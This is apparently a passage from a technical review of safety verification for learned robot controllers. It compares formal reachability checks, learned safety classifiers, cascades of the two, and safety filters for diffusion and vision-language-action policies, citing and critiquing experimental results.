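Lin and colleagues tested this on a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, which had to stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A network estimated the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. They set the error bounds to cover a chosen share of the network's errors on test images, and could prove the aircraft safe for 20 seconds with bounds that covered up to 99.68% of those errors. At 99.7% the proof failed, but it succeeded for a controller with different settings.

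Even 99.68% leaves a substantial gap, because the proof holds only if every estimate during those 20 seconds stays within bounds, and ten images a second produce 200 estimates. If their errors were independent, at least one would fall outside the bounds 47% of the time. One bad estimate would rarely push the aircraft off the runway, since the proof allows for the worst permitted error throughout. A long run of bad estimates, perhaps from glare on the camera, would be more dangerous.

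In a second test, a simulated rover drove in the dark, and its position error could grow by 10 centimetres a second in each direction until it switched on its headlights. Lin and colleagues computed how long it could safely drive without them. They also tried random sampling, which missed many of the unsafe states even with 10,000 simulated drives from each starting state. Random errors tend to cancel, so sampling can miss the persistent error to one side that would steer a rover into a rock.

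These calculations are too slow to repeat for every plan. Each value function for the aircraft took up to two seconds to compute, and bounding the rover's network took about half an hour. A robot can look up the results quickly while it moves, but they cover only the obstacles in the original calculation.

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower question of how much a small sensor error can change the network's command. Its tool computes guaranteed limits on the command when each input may be wrong by up to 0.01. The tool then simulates nine commands from within those limits for one control interval each. The limits are proven, but the collision test covers only those nine commands and doesn't look beyond the interval. The method also takes 2.5 seconds per state, which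 is too slow for online use.

He and colleagues ran the test on states from simulated drives and from 500 drives by a real wheeled robot. In simulation, 99.1% of states passed and 1.7% of drives ended in a collision. On the real robot, 99.2% of states passed, but 8% of drives ended in a collision. The steady pass rate is better read as a sign that the test missed a nearly fivefold rise in collisions, though He and colleagues take it as evidence that the safety margins carried over to the real robot. Even on drives that ended in a collision, 91% of states passed, because a robot can be in an inevitable collision state well before its next command makes it hit something.

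### Predicting in a world model

For a robot that handles rope, it isn't clear which numbers should make up the state. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) use a network to learn them. Their world model compresses camera images into 10 to 24 numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how an action will change them. A separate classifier learns which latent states violate a constraint, such as the rope touching an obstacle.

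The world model's predictions are imperfect, so the planner needs a disturbance bound here too. Nath and colleagues compare predicted and actual latent states on calibration data and use conformal prediction to choose the size of an ellipsoid that should contain the error e:

eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e ≤ q

Σ sets the ellipsoid's shape and q its size. The planner propagates these ellipsoids along each candidate plan, accounting for the feedback corrections the robot will make. It requires the resulting sets to avoid states the classifier marks as unsafe and to stay within the region the calibration data covers. To keep the error rate over a plan of T steps at or below α, the method allows each step an error rate of α/T.

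Nath and colleagues ran the planner from about 35 starting points in each of three simulated tasks. The table compares the planner with a version that treats the predictions as exact.

| Task | Safe runs, with error bounds | Safe runs, without | Planning time per step, with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm | 100% | 100% | 0.36 s |
| Moving a cube | 94% | 31% | 0.36 s |
| Moving a rope | 100% | 69% | 0.65 s |

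The error bounds made a large difference in two of the tasks and added little computing time. The planner is still too slow for its tasks, though, because the cube and rope recordings have a new frame every 50 milliseconds. Nath and colleagues also moved a rope with two real arms, but they used the ordinary planner without the safety constraints.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than the results. For the rope, Nath and colleagues set the permitted error rate at 0.4. If that rate applies to a whole plan, the theorem guarantees that the latent state stays within its computed sets at least 60% of the time. If it applies to each step, the theorem guarantees nothing over a ten-step plan. Any errors by the constraint classifier are additional. The calibration data also came from the same expert runs as the training data, and a planner searching for its own route may try motions that the world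 model predicts less well.

### How far a person can move

Without a forecast, a check can rely only on an assumed top speed for a person. If that speed is 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk, the person can be anywhere within 0.8 metres of their starting point after half a second and within 3.2 metres after two seconds. With 0.3 metres added for the body, the check has to keep the robot out of a circle of 3.8 square metres at half a second and 38 square metres at two seconds.

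If the person stands in the middle of a room 6 metres square, the half-second circle covers about 11% of the floor. The two-second circle covers 93% and leaves only the corners. A check that used the two-second circle for the whole plan would reject almost every plan. Checking the robot's position at each moment against the circle for that moment helps, because the circle is small early in the plan, but a two-second plan would still have to end in a corner.

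Limiting acceleration shrinks the set of positions a person could reach, proportionally most over short times. A person who can accelerate by at most 3 m/s² from a standing start can cover 0.38 metres in half a second, compared with 0.8 without the limit, and 2.8 metres in two seconds, compared with 3.2. If they are already walking at 1.6 m/s, they will be between 0.43 and 0.8 metres further along after half a second, so the robot can safely pass behind them. To use this limit, the robot must also measure the person's velocity, which adds another estimation error.

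If the engineer accepts passive safety, a robot that can stop safely needs the worst-case circle only until it is standing still. At 1.5 m/s, with the brakes and delays used earlier, stopping takes 0.8 seconds. The robot travels 0.83 metres in that time and the person up to 1.28, so with the body allowance, they must be about 2.4 metres apart when the robot starts to stop. At 3 m/s, they must be 4.8 metres apart. These distances are often workable in a warehouse aisle, but in a kitchen the robot would have to move slowly.

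A learned forecast leaves the robot far more room. If it places a person within 0.8 metres of a predicted point two seconds ahead, the area the robot must avoid is the same size as it would be half a second ahead without a forecast. But if forecasts are right 99% of the time and the robot makes five a second, one will be wrong about every 20 seconds, assuming independent errors. The errors may also occur when they are most dangerous. A network trained on adults who step aside for robots will predict that the next person steps aside, and a robot that relies on this may drive straight at a child who doesn't.

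In a reachability check, a bad forecast makes Λ too small. In a classifier, the effect depends on the labels. The network learns to reject most long plans near people if the oracle uses worst-case circles, and learns to predict that people will keep behaving as they did in the recordings if it uses recorded walks. The speed limit is also an assumption, which a person can violate by running or reaching out quickly with a hand.

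### Detecting a broken assumption

A robot can test its assumptions by comparing each new measurement with the reachable set it computed for that moment. If the measured state lies outside the set by more than the sensor error, then the model, a bound or the sensor is wrong, and the robot should start its fallback.

This test can miss an error for some time. Consider again the cart that starts within 2 centimetres of zero, moves at 0.9 to 1.1 m/s and faces a wall at 60 centimetres. Its plan is to drive for 0.2 seconds and then brake, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 3 m/s². According to the model, it will stop within 55 centimetres. Suppose it really starts at zero and moves at 1.25 m/s:

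- After 0.1 seconds it is at 12.5 centimetres. The predicted range is 7 to 13, so nothing looks wrong.
- After 0.2 seconds it is at 25 centimetres. The predicted range is 16 to 24, so the alarm goes off.
- Braking from there, it would need until 63.5 centimetres to stop, so it hits the wall.

The alarm doesn't help, because the cart was about to brake anyway. If the starting position had been known to within 1 centimetre, the first range would have been 8 to 12, and the cart could have stopped at 51 centimetres. A wide starting set makes the check more cautious, but it also means violations take longer to detect.

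*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) reports a more sensitive test on a real quadrotor. The program measured the disturbance as the difference between observed and predicted acceleration, then estimated the probability that the disturbance still lay within the assumed ±2 m/s². When this probability fell too low, a safe controller took over. During the flight, the experimenters switched on a fan near the floor. The quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly without the test, but when the test was running it detected the airflow and stayed away from the floor for the rest of the flight.

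The robot can then learn a better bound. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* (Rai, Meier and Shih, 2020) proposes starting with a cautious safe set and updating it as the robot gathers data. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) replaces a fixed disturbance bound with a 99.7% confidence interval learned in flight. The new bound can also be wrong. In another flight from the 2017 work, a bound learned from ten seconds of data gave a safe set that was too large. The program detected the mismatch and kept the quadrotor away from the floor until it had computed a better bound from 20 seconds of data.

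A learned classifier can't run this test alone, because it outputs a score instead of a predicted state. A rule that flags unfamiliar inputs can't replace the test either, because the robot's position, speed and plan may all look ordinary on a patch of ice. The robot therefore needs a separate model to predict its motion, even if a classifier makes the safety decision.

The fan's effect on the quadrotor grew gradually during the descent, which provided some warning. Ice has no effect on a robot's motion until the wheels are on it. Worn brakes are even harder to detect, because a robot with worn brakes still follows its predicted path exactly while driving at constant speed. The fault first shows when the robot brakes, and by then it may already be relying on the fallback. Testing the brakes at low speed before each run would reveal the fault while there is still room to stop.

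## Using the two checks in a replanning loop

A wrong model or forecast undermines both kinds of check, so an engineer has to choose between them based on other properties. A replanner needs results before its deadline, often for many candidate plans, and it has to keep working when someone moves furniture or retrains the controller. The table compares a formal check that computes reachable sets while the robot runs with a learned classifier that classifies plans as safe or unsafe.

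| What the replanner needs | Formal reachability check | Learned plan classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Time per plan | About 10 ms to several hundred | Usually 1 to 10 ms |
| One more second of horizon | More steps and looser sets | No extra time per query, but new labels and training |
| Many candidates at once | Parallel on a graphics processor, one by one on a small computer | One batch |
| Gradients | Only from differentiable tools, but sound within the model | Always available, but may lead to the network's mistakes |
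| Direction of error | False rejects only, if the model and bounds hold | Both false accepts and false rejects |
| New obstacle | Compare the sets with it | No extra work if the network takes obstacles as input, otherwise new labels |
| New controller | No change for a fixed plan | Labels stay correct, but the error rate needs measuring again |

Gradients matter to planners that improve a plan in small steps, because a yes-or-no check doesn't show which way to change it. In *Reachability-based Trajectory Design with Neural Implicit Safety Constraints*, Michaux, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a network for robot arms that estimates the distance between an obstacle and all the space the arm would sweep through. Its gradient shows which change to the plan would increase that distance. The network replaces a zonotope calculation that Michaux and colleagues found too slow for arms with many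 joints, but it doesn't provide the proof that calculation did. It can handle new obstacles because the program represents every obstacle as cubes of one fixed size, using several for a larger object.

### A learned filter and a formal certificate on one task

Direct comparisons are rare, but Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) made one in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, using a simulated unicycle, a simple model of a wheeled robot. The robot had to follow a ten-second path from a learned planner. In one version, a safety filter based on a neural control barrier function overrode the controller whenever a command looked unsafe, and the robot stayed safe in 46.4% of 1,000 runs. The formal method certified its own version as safe from every allowed starting state. Nath and colleagues attribute the filter's failures to its training, which enforces the barrier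 condition only at sampled states.

The formal method analyses a small controller instead of the planner, which is far larger than the few hundred neurons that network-bounding tools can handle. Nath and colleagues treat one finished plan as fixed and train the controller, a network with at most about 100 neurons, to steer the robot along it. The program then writes out all 100 time steps, including the controller's responses, as one long calculation and uses CROWN-style methods to bound the set of states the robot could reach at each step. Bounding the steps together avoids enclosing the set in a new box after each one, which reduces the wrapping effect. If every set is clear of obstacles and the last lies inside the goal region, the plan is safe for all the starting states and disturbances that the analysis allowed.

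All of this happens before the robot moves. The certificate for the wheeled robot took 101 seconds to compute on a desktop computer, about ten times as long as the motion it covers. With a learned model of the robot's dynamics, it took 52 seconds. For a drone with 12 state variables, certifying a five-second flight took 36 minutes.

At run time, the program asks the large planner for a plan, finds the most similar plan in a library of certified ones, and has the robot follow that instead. How closely the robot imitates its planner therefore depends on the size of the library. Suppose p is the chance that a random plan from the planner is close enough to the one the robot wants. If plans that close are also certifiable, the library contains one with probability at least 1 − α after

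C ≥ ln(1/α) / p

draws. For p = 5% and a probability of 95%, that means 60 plans. At the times above, certifying them would take about 1.7 hours for the wheeled robot and 36 hours for the drone.

Handling new obstacles takes much less work, because the sets describe only where the robot can go. In a test with a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane, comparing a stored collection of sets with a new arrangement of obstacles took 122 milliseconds. That would fit into a replanning period of 200 milliseconds but not one of 50 milliseconds.

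The comparison is a weak guide to learned filters in general because it involves one network on one task and two methods that do different things. The filter had to react to whatever state the robot was in, whereas the certificate covers a chosen plan, and Nath and colleagues discard plans they cannot certify. If the filter was attached to the same tracking controller that the certificate covers, that controller would have been safe on its own, and the filter's interventions caused the failures, which would point to a badly trained filter. The cause that Nath and colleagues give is still relevant to other neural barrier functions, since they are typically trained in the same way.

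The tracking controller also accounts for part of the formal method's results. In the drone test, 78.5% of 126 plans from a diffusion planner were safe when the drone replayed them without feedback. When the small controller corrected the drone's path, 94.4% were safe, before any certification. For another kind of generative planner, the figures were 68.5% and 81.5%. The rest of the improvement came from using the certificate to choose which plans to keep.

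Nath and colleagues also show why sampling can miss dangers. For one drone plan, a million random simulations produced only seven collisions, while the computed reachable set touched the obstacle at once. A classifier trained on those simulations would have had seven unsafe examples.

### Ranking with a classifier, deciding with a formal check

The two checks can also run as a cascade. A classifier scores all the candidate plans, and the formal check then runs on them in order of score until one passes. The robot executes only a plan that has passed the formal check.

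Suppose the robot has 50 milliseconds, the classifier needs 1 millisecond for all the candidates, and each formal check takes 15. Three checks then fit:

1 + 3 × 15 = 46 ms

If the program picks three candidates at random and each has a 50% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. If ranking raises each candidate's chance to 90%, the chance that at least one passes rises to 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%. A robot that replans five times a second would then fail to find a new plan once every 200 seconds on average, rather than once every 1.6 seconds.

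Both figures assume that the candidates pass or fail independently, but plans from one planner often share a fault, such as passing a person on the wrong side. If all three always pass or fail together, the second and third checks add nothing, and the chances are only 50% and 90%. The program can reduce this problem by checking plans that differ, such as the best one on each side of the person.

The classifier doesn't have to be very accurate. If half of the candidates would pass the formal check, a classifier that keeps 90% of the passing candidates and 10% of the failing ones leaves a pool in which 90% would pass. A 10% false-accept rate would be far too high if the classifier decided alone. The classifier helps even more when good plans are scarce. If only 5% of a large pool would pass, using it first raises the chance of finding a passing plan within three formal checks from 14% to 69%.

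The screen's mistakes can waste the robot's time or make it miss a safe plan. When the screen ranks an unsafe plan highly, the formal check rejects the plan, which uses up 15 of the robot's 50 milliseconds. After three such mistakes in one cycle, the robot has to continue along its last verified trajectory. When the screen ranks a safe plan too low, the formal check may never reach it. This hardly matters in open space, where many other plans would work, but in a narrow gap that plan may have been the only way through. Neither mistake puts an unsafe plan into motion, provided the formal check is sound. Even a planner that searches for high scores can only waste checks, because the proof covers every plan the formal check accepts, however the planner found it.

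The best timing evidence comes from grasping. In *Learning Motion Feasibility from Point Clouds in Cluttered Environments*, Ansari, Arthi and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict whether a seven-joint arm could reach a given grasp on a cluttered table. The slow check was a motion planner that tries random movements until it finds a collision-free path. It took 67 milliseconds on average when it found a path. When it found none, it ran to its limit of 10,000 iterations, which took 754 milliseconds on average and sometimes about two seconds. The networks took 4 to 9 milliseconds per grasp in both cases.

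Ansari and colleagues tried two kinds of cascade. In the first, the network discarded every grasp that scored below a threshold. This cut the planner's total time on 5,568 grasps from 5,470 seconds to 600, but it also discarded 7.7% of the feasible grasps, or about 105. About 73% of the grasps that reached the planner were feasible, up from 25%. In the second, the network ranked the grasps without discarding any, and the average time to the first feasible grasp fell from 820 milliseconds to 201.

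Ranking grasps was also more reliable than using a fixed threshold in unfamiliar surroundings, because the order of the scores remained useful even when the scores drifted. On tables with new objects in new layouts, the best network rejected 19% of feasible grasps at its usual threshold. Yet in all 18 tests on crowded or unfamiliar tables, at least one of its five highest-scoring grasps was feasible.

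These results provide little evidence about safety. An "infeasible" label means only that the planner stopped without finding a path, and the planner checks paths for collisions without accounting for disturbances or tracking errors. The timings also apply only partly to a 50-millisecond loop. At the reported rate of 430 grasps a second, scoring a batch of 64 takes about 150 milliseconds, so a 1-millisecond screen would need a much smaller network or far fewer candidates. A cascade is also pointless when the formal check is about as fast as the screen.

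### Ending a short horizon in a learned constraint

Ranking does not help if a single formal check is too slow. One way to shorten the check is to cover only the first part of the motion explicitly and use a learned safety value function to evaluate the state at the end of that part.

Model predictive control offers a natural place for such a function. In every cycle, this kind of planner optimises a short sequence of controls, and the robot executes the first of them. The solver can require

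g(x_i) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, N − 1, and V̂(x_N) ≥ 0

where g is the distance to the nearest obstacle, x_i is the predicted state after i steps, and V̂ is the learned value. The last condition is a terminal constraint. The solver evaluates the network at only one point of each path it considers, so extra steps add no further queries.

In the earlier braking example, the vehicle's one-second plan may end half a metre from the wall at 3 m/s. A planner that checks only distance accepts this plan, but an accurate terminal constraint rejects it because the true value at that state is −1 metre.

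In *Learning Maximal Safe Sets Using Hypernetworks for MPC-based Local Trajectory Planning*, Derajić, Bouzidi and colleagues (2024) report success rates up to 52% higher than the best alternative with stationary obstacles. A later version of the method, described in *Residual Neural Terminal Constraint for MPC-based Collision Avoidance in Dynamic Environments* (Derajić, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2025), also handles moving obstacles. Its network receives a forecast in which each obstacle keeps its present velocity. They tested four planners, each planning one second ahead, on a wheeled robot while people deliberately walked across its path.

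| Rule for avoiding people | Runs without a collision | Average solving time | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 4 of 10 | 2.9 ms | 13.0 s |
| Hand-designed barrier function | 7 of 10 | 3.1 ms | 14.0 s |
| Ruling out velocities that lead to a collision | 7 of 10 | 6.9 ms | 14.7 s |
| Learned terminal constraint | 10 of 10 | 4.2 ms | 12.8 s |

The learned constraint's advantage over distance alone is too large to plausibly be luck, but its advantage over the other two methods could be. If two equally good methods had three failures between them in 20 runs, one particular method would have all three about one time in ten. Ten runs without a collision also cannot rule out a collision rate of 26%. However, the learned constraint also did better in simulations with 100 arrangements of obstacles, at every horizon length and most clearly at short ones.

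The experiment tests a robot's ability to get out of the way more than its ability to brake. The robot's top speed was 0.5 m/s, and the model used to produce the training labels lets it change speed instantly. The obstacles in the training data moved at up to 1 m/s, so the network mainly had to learn when a faster obstacle would catch the robot. Labeling 40,000 scenes took about 20 hours, and training the network took another 15.

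V̂ can still exceed the true value, so an accepted plan can end in an inevitable collision state. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) describes a fallback for when the solver then finds no acceptable plan. The robot keeps following its last good plan while a second processor searches for a safe abort trajectory that starts near the end of that plan. If the solver keeps failing, the robot switches to the abort trajectory. With ten steps of 0.1 seconds, the second processor has roughly 0.9 seconds for the search, far more than a single replanning period. However, no abort trajectory exists if the plan ends in an inevitable collision state.

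These planners predict a single path rather than a reachable set. To combine the idea with a formal check, the program would have to show that V̂ is positive over the whole final set, for instance with CROWN bounds. A shorter check could still save worthwhile time. In the earlier example, checking the 1.3-second horizon for a robot at 3 m/s took 65 milliseconds. Checking only half a second would take 25 milliseconds, leaving half of a 50-millisecond budget for bounding the network. The proof would then cover only the first half-second, and safety after that would depend on the network being right. Checking a complete stop explicitly is better if there is time.

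### Choosing subgoals by reachability

The previous combinations accept or reject the controller's plans. A check can also change what the controller aims for. Potteiger, Manzanas-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reachability for Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Autonomous Navigation*, did this with a network that had learned to fly a simulated drone to a given point but had never trained with obstacles. An ordinary path planner first laid out waypoints around the known obstacles. Then, ten times a second, the program did the following:

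1. Place five possible subgoals on the line between the previous waypoint and the next one, within 5 metres of the drone in either direction.
2. Start with the subgoal nearest the next waypoint and compute where the drone could be over the next second if the network flew toward it.
3. If those sets avoid the obstacles' predicted positions at each moment, give the network that subgoal. Otherwise try the next one.

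Each subgoal gets an equal share of the 100-millisecond limit. The check uses the same anytime method as Musau and colleagues' racing car, but it predicts the network's later commands instead of assuming the first command stays fixed. This is practical because the network's input is the drone's state rather than camera or laser scanner data.

The program ran on a Jetson Nano, a small onboard computer, and each method was tested on 1,000 flight routes. A failure is a collision, a timeout or a moment when no subgoal was safe.

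| Method | Failures, stationary obstacles | Failures, moving obstacles | Time to goal, stationary obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints only | 33.8% | 57.0% | 13.5 s |
| Learned monitor | 0.4% | 16.3% | 30.5 s |
| Reachability, fixed command | 0.1% | 14.9% | 18.0 s |
| Reachability, predicted commands | 0.0% | 6.6% | 18.0 s |

Choosing a subgoal took 8 milliseconds on average with stationary obstacles and 11 with moving ones. The program missed no deadlines in more than 30,000 decisions, though this result does not rule out a miss about every 17 minutes. Predicting the network's commands had little effect on failures among stationary obstacles but more than halved them among moving ones.

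The learned monitor in this test balances the 46.4% result. It also relied on a network to judge safety, but with stationary obstacles it failed on only four routes in 1,000. Its main weakness was caution, as it drew a large circle around everywhere the drone might ever go, which made flights take much longer. Potteiger and colleagues attribute many of its failures to timeouts and hesitation near obstacles.

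The reachability method does not compute a strict enclosure, so a drone could leave the predicted boxes even if the model were perfect. At each step, the program computes the network's command at the centre of the current box and applies it to the whole box, although the network might steer differently near the edges. Bounding the network's output over each box would fix this, but Potteiger and colleagues consider that too slow for real time. The starting box also has no width, as if the drone's position and speed were known exactly. The method has no verified fallback either, so someone else has to intervene when all five subgoals fail.

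### Testing the claim that no checker is free

Wan and colleagues use two properties, availability and credibility, to compare programs that judge robot behaviour. A program has high availability if its verdicts take little compute and come early and often, and high credibility if a good score from it is strong evidence about the behaviour. They find that credibility falls as availability rises, which they summarise as "no free checker".

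The cascade combines the speed of a classifier with the credibility of a proof by using the classifier only to rank plans and leaving the decision to execute to the formal check. According to Wan and colleagues, a program that decides at run time whether a motion may go ahead must have no weakness that a search could exploit, while good average accuracy is enough for ranking. Only the formal check therefore has to meet the stricter standard. However, the robot must still run a full formal check on every plan it executes, which limits how much time ranking can save. In the 50-millisecond example, ranking reduces the average time spent per cycle from 26 milliseconds to about 18, and even perfect ranking could not bring it below 16. If one formal check took 60 milliseconds, ranking would be useless because not even one check would finish within the 50-millisecond limit.

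The library of certified plans comes closer to being an exception because its verdicts are formal and the robot can look them up quickly. However, preparing the library takes hours, and the robot can use only the plans in it. A learned terminal constraint is undemanding in both respects, but its assurance weakens where the explicit horizon ends. The subgoal method makes ten decisions a second on a small computer, partly because it gives up strict enclosure.

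The claim therefore holds if we count preparation and lost options, but it is too strong if we count only run time. Wan and colleagues themselves say that formal checks take little computation once the program knows the state it needs, and for a robot with simple dynamics a formal check can be both quick and credible. A slow check is not necessarily credible either. The tool that He and colleagues tested took seconds per state and still passed most states on drives that ended in a collision.

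*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, points out that a plan can pass either kind of verification while relying on outdated sensor data or leaving out contact between objects. A faster check leaves more time to take a new measurement, but someone still has to add the contact forces to the model.

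## Checking plans from diffusion and vision-language-action policies

Diffusion policies and vision-language-action models output plans as action chunks, or blocks of consecutive actions. The policy starts from random noise, so two runs on the same image can give different chunks. Chunks can be long. In tests by Römer and colleagues, SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, returned 50 actions at a time, and the arm carried out only six of them.

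Without a check, such policies can do very badly around obstacles. *VLA-Stem* (2026) reports that π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, completed a simulated cube-picking task in 72% of runs without obstacles. It completed the task without a collision in 3% of runs with stationary obstacles and 1% of runs with moving ones.

An action chunk gives the safety check an explicit motion to verify. Because the policy samples chunks randomly, it can supply another if the first one fails. Correcting a chunk is harder because the demonstrations usually contain no interventions by a safety filter. A filter that pushes the arm sideways may move it into a state outside the training data, and the policy's next chunk may be useless.

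### Braking along the intended path

Römer and colleagues avoid this problem with PACS, short for path-consistent safety filtering. It keeps the arm on the path that the policy chose and changes only the speed:

1. Add up the joint movements in the chunk to get a series of waypoints.
2. Compute the fastest trajectory through the waypoints that respects the arm's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).
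3. Every millisecond, take the next short piece of this trajectory, attach a stop along the same path, and compute where the arm and the person could be during that motion.
4. If the motion meets the safety rule, execute the piece. Otherwise, follow the last stop that passed.

The second instruction takes about 5 milliseconds per chunk. Each safety check averages 0.20 milliseconds, well within a one-millisecond cycle, but Römer and colleagues do not report a worst-case time. The arm always has a verified stop available, so the usual induction argument applies.

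Braking could disrupt a policy trained only on arm motion at normal speed, so the policies on the real arm received images and joint angles but no velocities.

The safety rule depends on the task. When the arm sorts blocks beside a person, it must have stopped before contact becomes possible. When it takes a block from someone's hand or puts a fork in their mouth, the task requires contact, so the rule limits the arm's kinetic energy instead. The limit is 0.265 joules for a hand that can move freely, 0.014 joules for a hand that the arm could clamp, and 0.001 joules for the fork near the face.

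In simulation, the arm had to lift a cube, put a can in a bin and fit a square nut over a peg while a ball moved across the table. The results table gives the share of 100 runs in which the arm completed each task.

| Controller | Cube | Can | Nut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control of the hand, no check | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| PACS trajectory without braking | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
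| Control barrier function | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| PACS, one action at a time, limited energy | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| PACS, no contact while moving | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| PACS, limited energy | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

The second row is the right baseline for measuring the effect of braking, because the arm follows the same kind of trajectory but never brakes. PACS scores 0.69 or 0.72 against 0.70, so braking had no measurable effect on task success. The controller in the first row scores 0.91, but it moves the hand directly, while the others convert hand movements into joint movements. Römer and colleagues attribute most of the drop to inaccuracies in this conversion. The first controller also executed eight actions per chunk instead of two, which may explain some of the drop. An engineer whose policy outputs hand movements would still have to accept this drop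 or find a better conversion. The policies on the real arm output joint movements, so they needed no conversion.

On the real arm, the policies completed 80% of tasks with PACS and 79% without it, over 30 runs for each of four combinations of policy and task. No safety violations occurred with PACS. The counted runs with the fork used a printed face with a cut-out mouth. In the sorting task, the success rate was 43% with a control barrier function and 80% with PACS. Recordings of the hand's path show the barrier function pushing the arm out of the region the demonstrations covered.

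PACS works well for obstacles that move out of the way. If someone leaves a box in the arm's path, the arm stops in front of it, and the policy may keep generating the same route. Römer and colleagues leave such obstacles to future work on replanning.

### Substituting a backup plan

*RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) handles stationary obstacles by replacing a rejected chunk with a plan from a conventional planner. The program first encloses the space that the arm will sweep through during the part of the chunk it is about to execute (8 or 16 of 32 actions). A chunk specifies the arm's position only at separate instants, so the program bounds each joint's angle between them using the joint's speed and an assumed maximum acceleration. It then uses ARMTD, the planner with precomputed joint sets, to search for a stopping motion that begins where this part ends. If the enclosed space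 touches an obstacle or ARMTD finds no safe stop, the arm follows the backup plan from the previous cycle.

The acceleration bound comes from the demonstrations, with a small margin added. If the arm accelerates beyond this bound, it can leave the enclosure.

Jung and colleagues tested RAIL in simulation with a diffusion policy and with ACT, another imitation-learning method that outputs chunks of actions. The arm had to pick a can out of clutter and place it in a bin.

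| Policy | Completed | Completed safely | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 78% | 58% | 723 |
| Diffusion policy with RAIL | 68% | 68% | 1,385 |
| ACT | 74% | 62% | 1,435 |
| ACT with RAIL | 58% | 58% | 1,294 |

Neither policy collided when RAIL was on. Both had learned to push the clutter aside, so some of their successes without RAIL depended on collisions. The diffusion policy completed more tasks safely with RAIL but needed nearly twice as many steps, because it kept proposing action chunks that RAIL rejected.

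The benefit also depended on how many actions from each chunk the arm executed. Averaged over eight trained versions, RAIL raised the diffusion policy's safe success rate by 9 percentage points when the arm executed 8 actions at a time and by 2 points when it executed 16. ACT's rate rose by 2 points with 8 actions and fell by 7 with 16. Executing fewer actions at a time probably helps because each rejection then discards less of the policy's plan.

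In a simulated maze, the diffusion policy alone reached the goal in every run, but safely in only 15%. The backup planner alone reached it in 58%, because it does not look far enough ahead to find a way through. Together they reached it safely in 97%. The diffusion policy's low safety rate was partly by design, because Jung and colleagues had added a safety rule that the training data violated.

On a real arm, RAIL took 0.42 seconds per plan, about twice the replanning period of Römer and colleagues' arm. The policy also has to compute its next chunk while the arm carries out the current one, so the program must predict what the policy will observe when the next chunk starts. Jung and colleagues predicted joint angles and object positions, but a camera image would be much harder to predict.

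### Correcting the chunk

A control barrier function can steer an arm around an obstacle, which PACS cannot do, but it doesn't guide the arm back to its task. Park, Hong and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, using π0.5 and AEGIS, an existing filter based on such a function. Their program predicts the hand's path from the chunk. If an obstacle blocks the path, the program places waypoints to the obstacle's left or right and a final one where the hand should rejoin the path. The filter then favours safe actions that lead toward the next waypoint.

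In simulation, the share of tasks that the robot completed without a collision rose only slightly, from 47.2% to 49.7% on average. Judging from the percentages, there were probably 320 episodes in all, so this is about eight more successes, which could easily be chance. One group of tasks improved from 41% to 55%, while another fell from 74% to 68%. Although the filter never relaxed the barrier condition, the robot still collided in 31% of episodes, presumably because the model behind the condition missed some contacts.

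Correcting all the actions in a chunk together may work better than correcting them one by one. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) reports that this greatly reduces back-and-forth corrections, and describes a real robot that went around a bottle and finished its task. A filter must also handle a policy that might pass an obstacle on either side, since the average of the two routes can run straight into it. To address this, *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) describes a filter that looks for a safe trajectory close to the policy's whole distribution of plans instead of a single reference.

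*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) shortens an unsafe action but keeps its direction in joint space. The program samples arm positions around the current one, tests them for collisions in a simulator, and cuts away regions until it has a convex set that is probably almost free of collisions. With the settings listed in the paper, there is 99.5% confidence that at most 2% of the set's volume is in collision. For a chunk of 16 actions, the confidence that this holds for every set falls to 92%. The guarantee is about volume, so it does not limit the chance that the arm's path crosses the part of the set that is in collision. It also assumes that obstacles hardly move.

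### Drawing several chunks and choosing one

If a policy samples at random, the robot can also choose among several samples. *CAST* (Moroncelli and Roveda, *Certify, Then Select*, 2026) draws eight chunks from the policy, discards those that fail a safety test, and executes the best of the remaining ones. Five small networks, trained on the policy's earlier runs, estimate how likely each chunk is to succeed. If no chunk passes, the robot corrects one of them or executes a backup.

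Sampling several chunks and checking each one works only if the policy proposes safe chunks often enough. If each chunk independently has a 20% chance of passing, at least one of eight passes 83% of the time, but if the chance is 5%, this drops to 34%. When Moroncelli and Roveda put a pillar where the arm had to insert a nut, all eight chunks failed in 56% of decisions.

The safety test requires the predicted distance to the obstacle to exceed a margin for prediction errors. In several of the can experiments, the test covered only the four actions in the chunk, or 0.2 seconds, and did not include a stop, so "certified" is a much weaker guarantee in those experiments than it is for PACS or RAIL. The table gives the share of 200 simulated runs in which the arm delivered the can without breaking a constraint.

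| Method | Moving obstacle | Limit on effort | Pillar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| One chunk, corrected | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| First chunk that passes | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Highest-ranked chunk, then corrected | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| CAST | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

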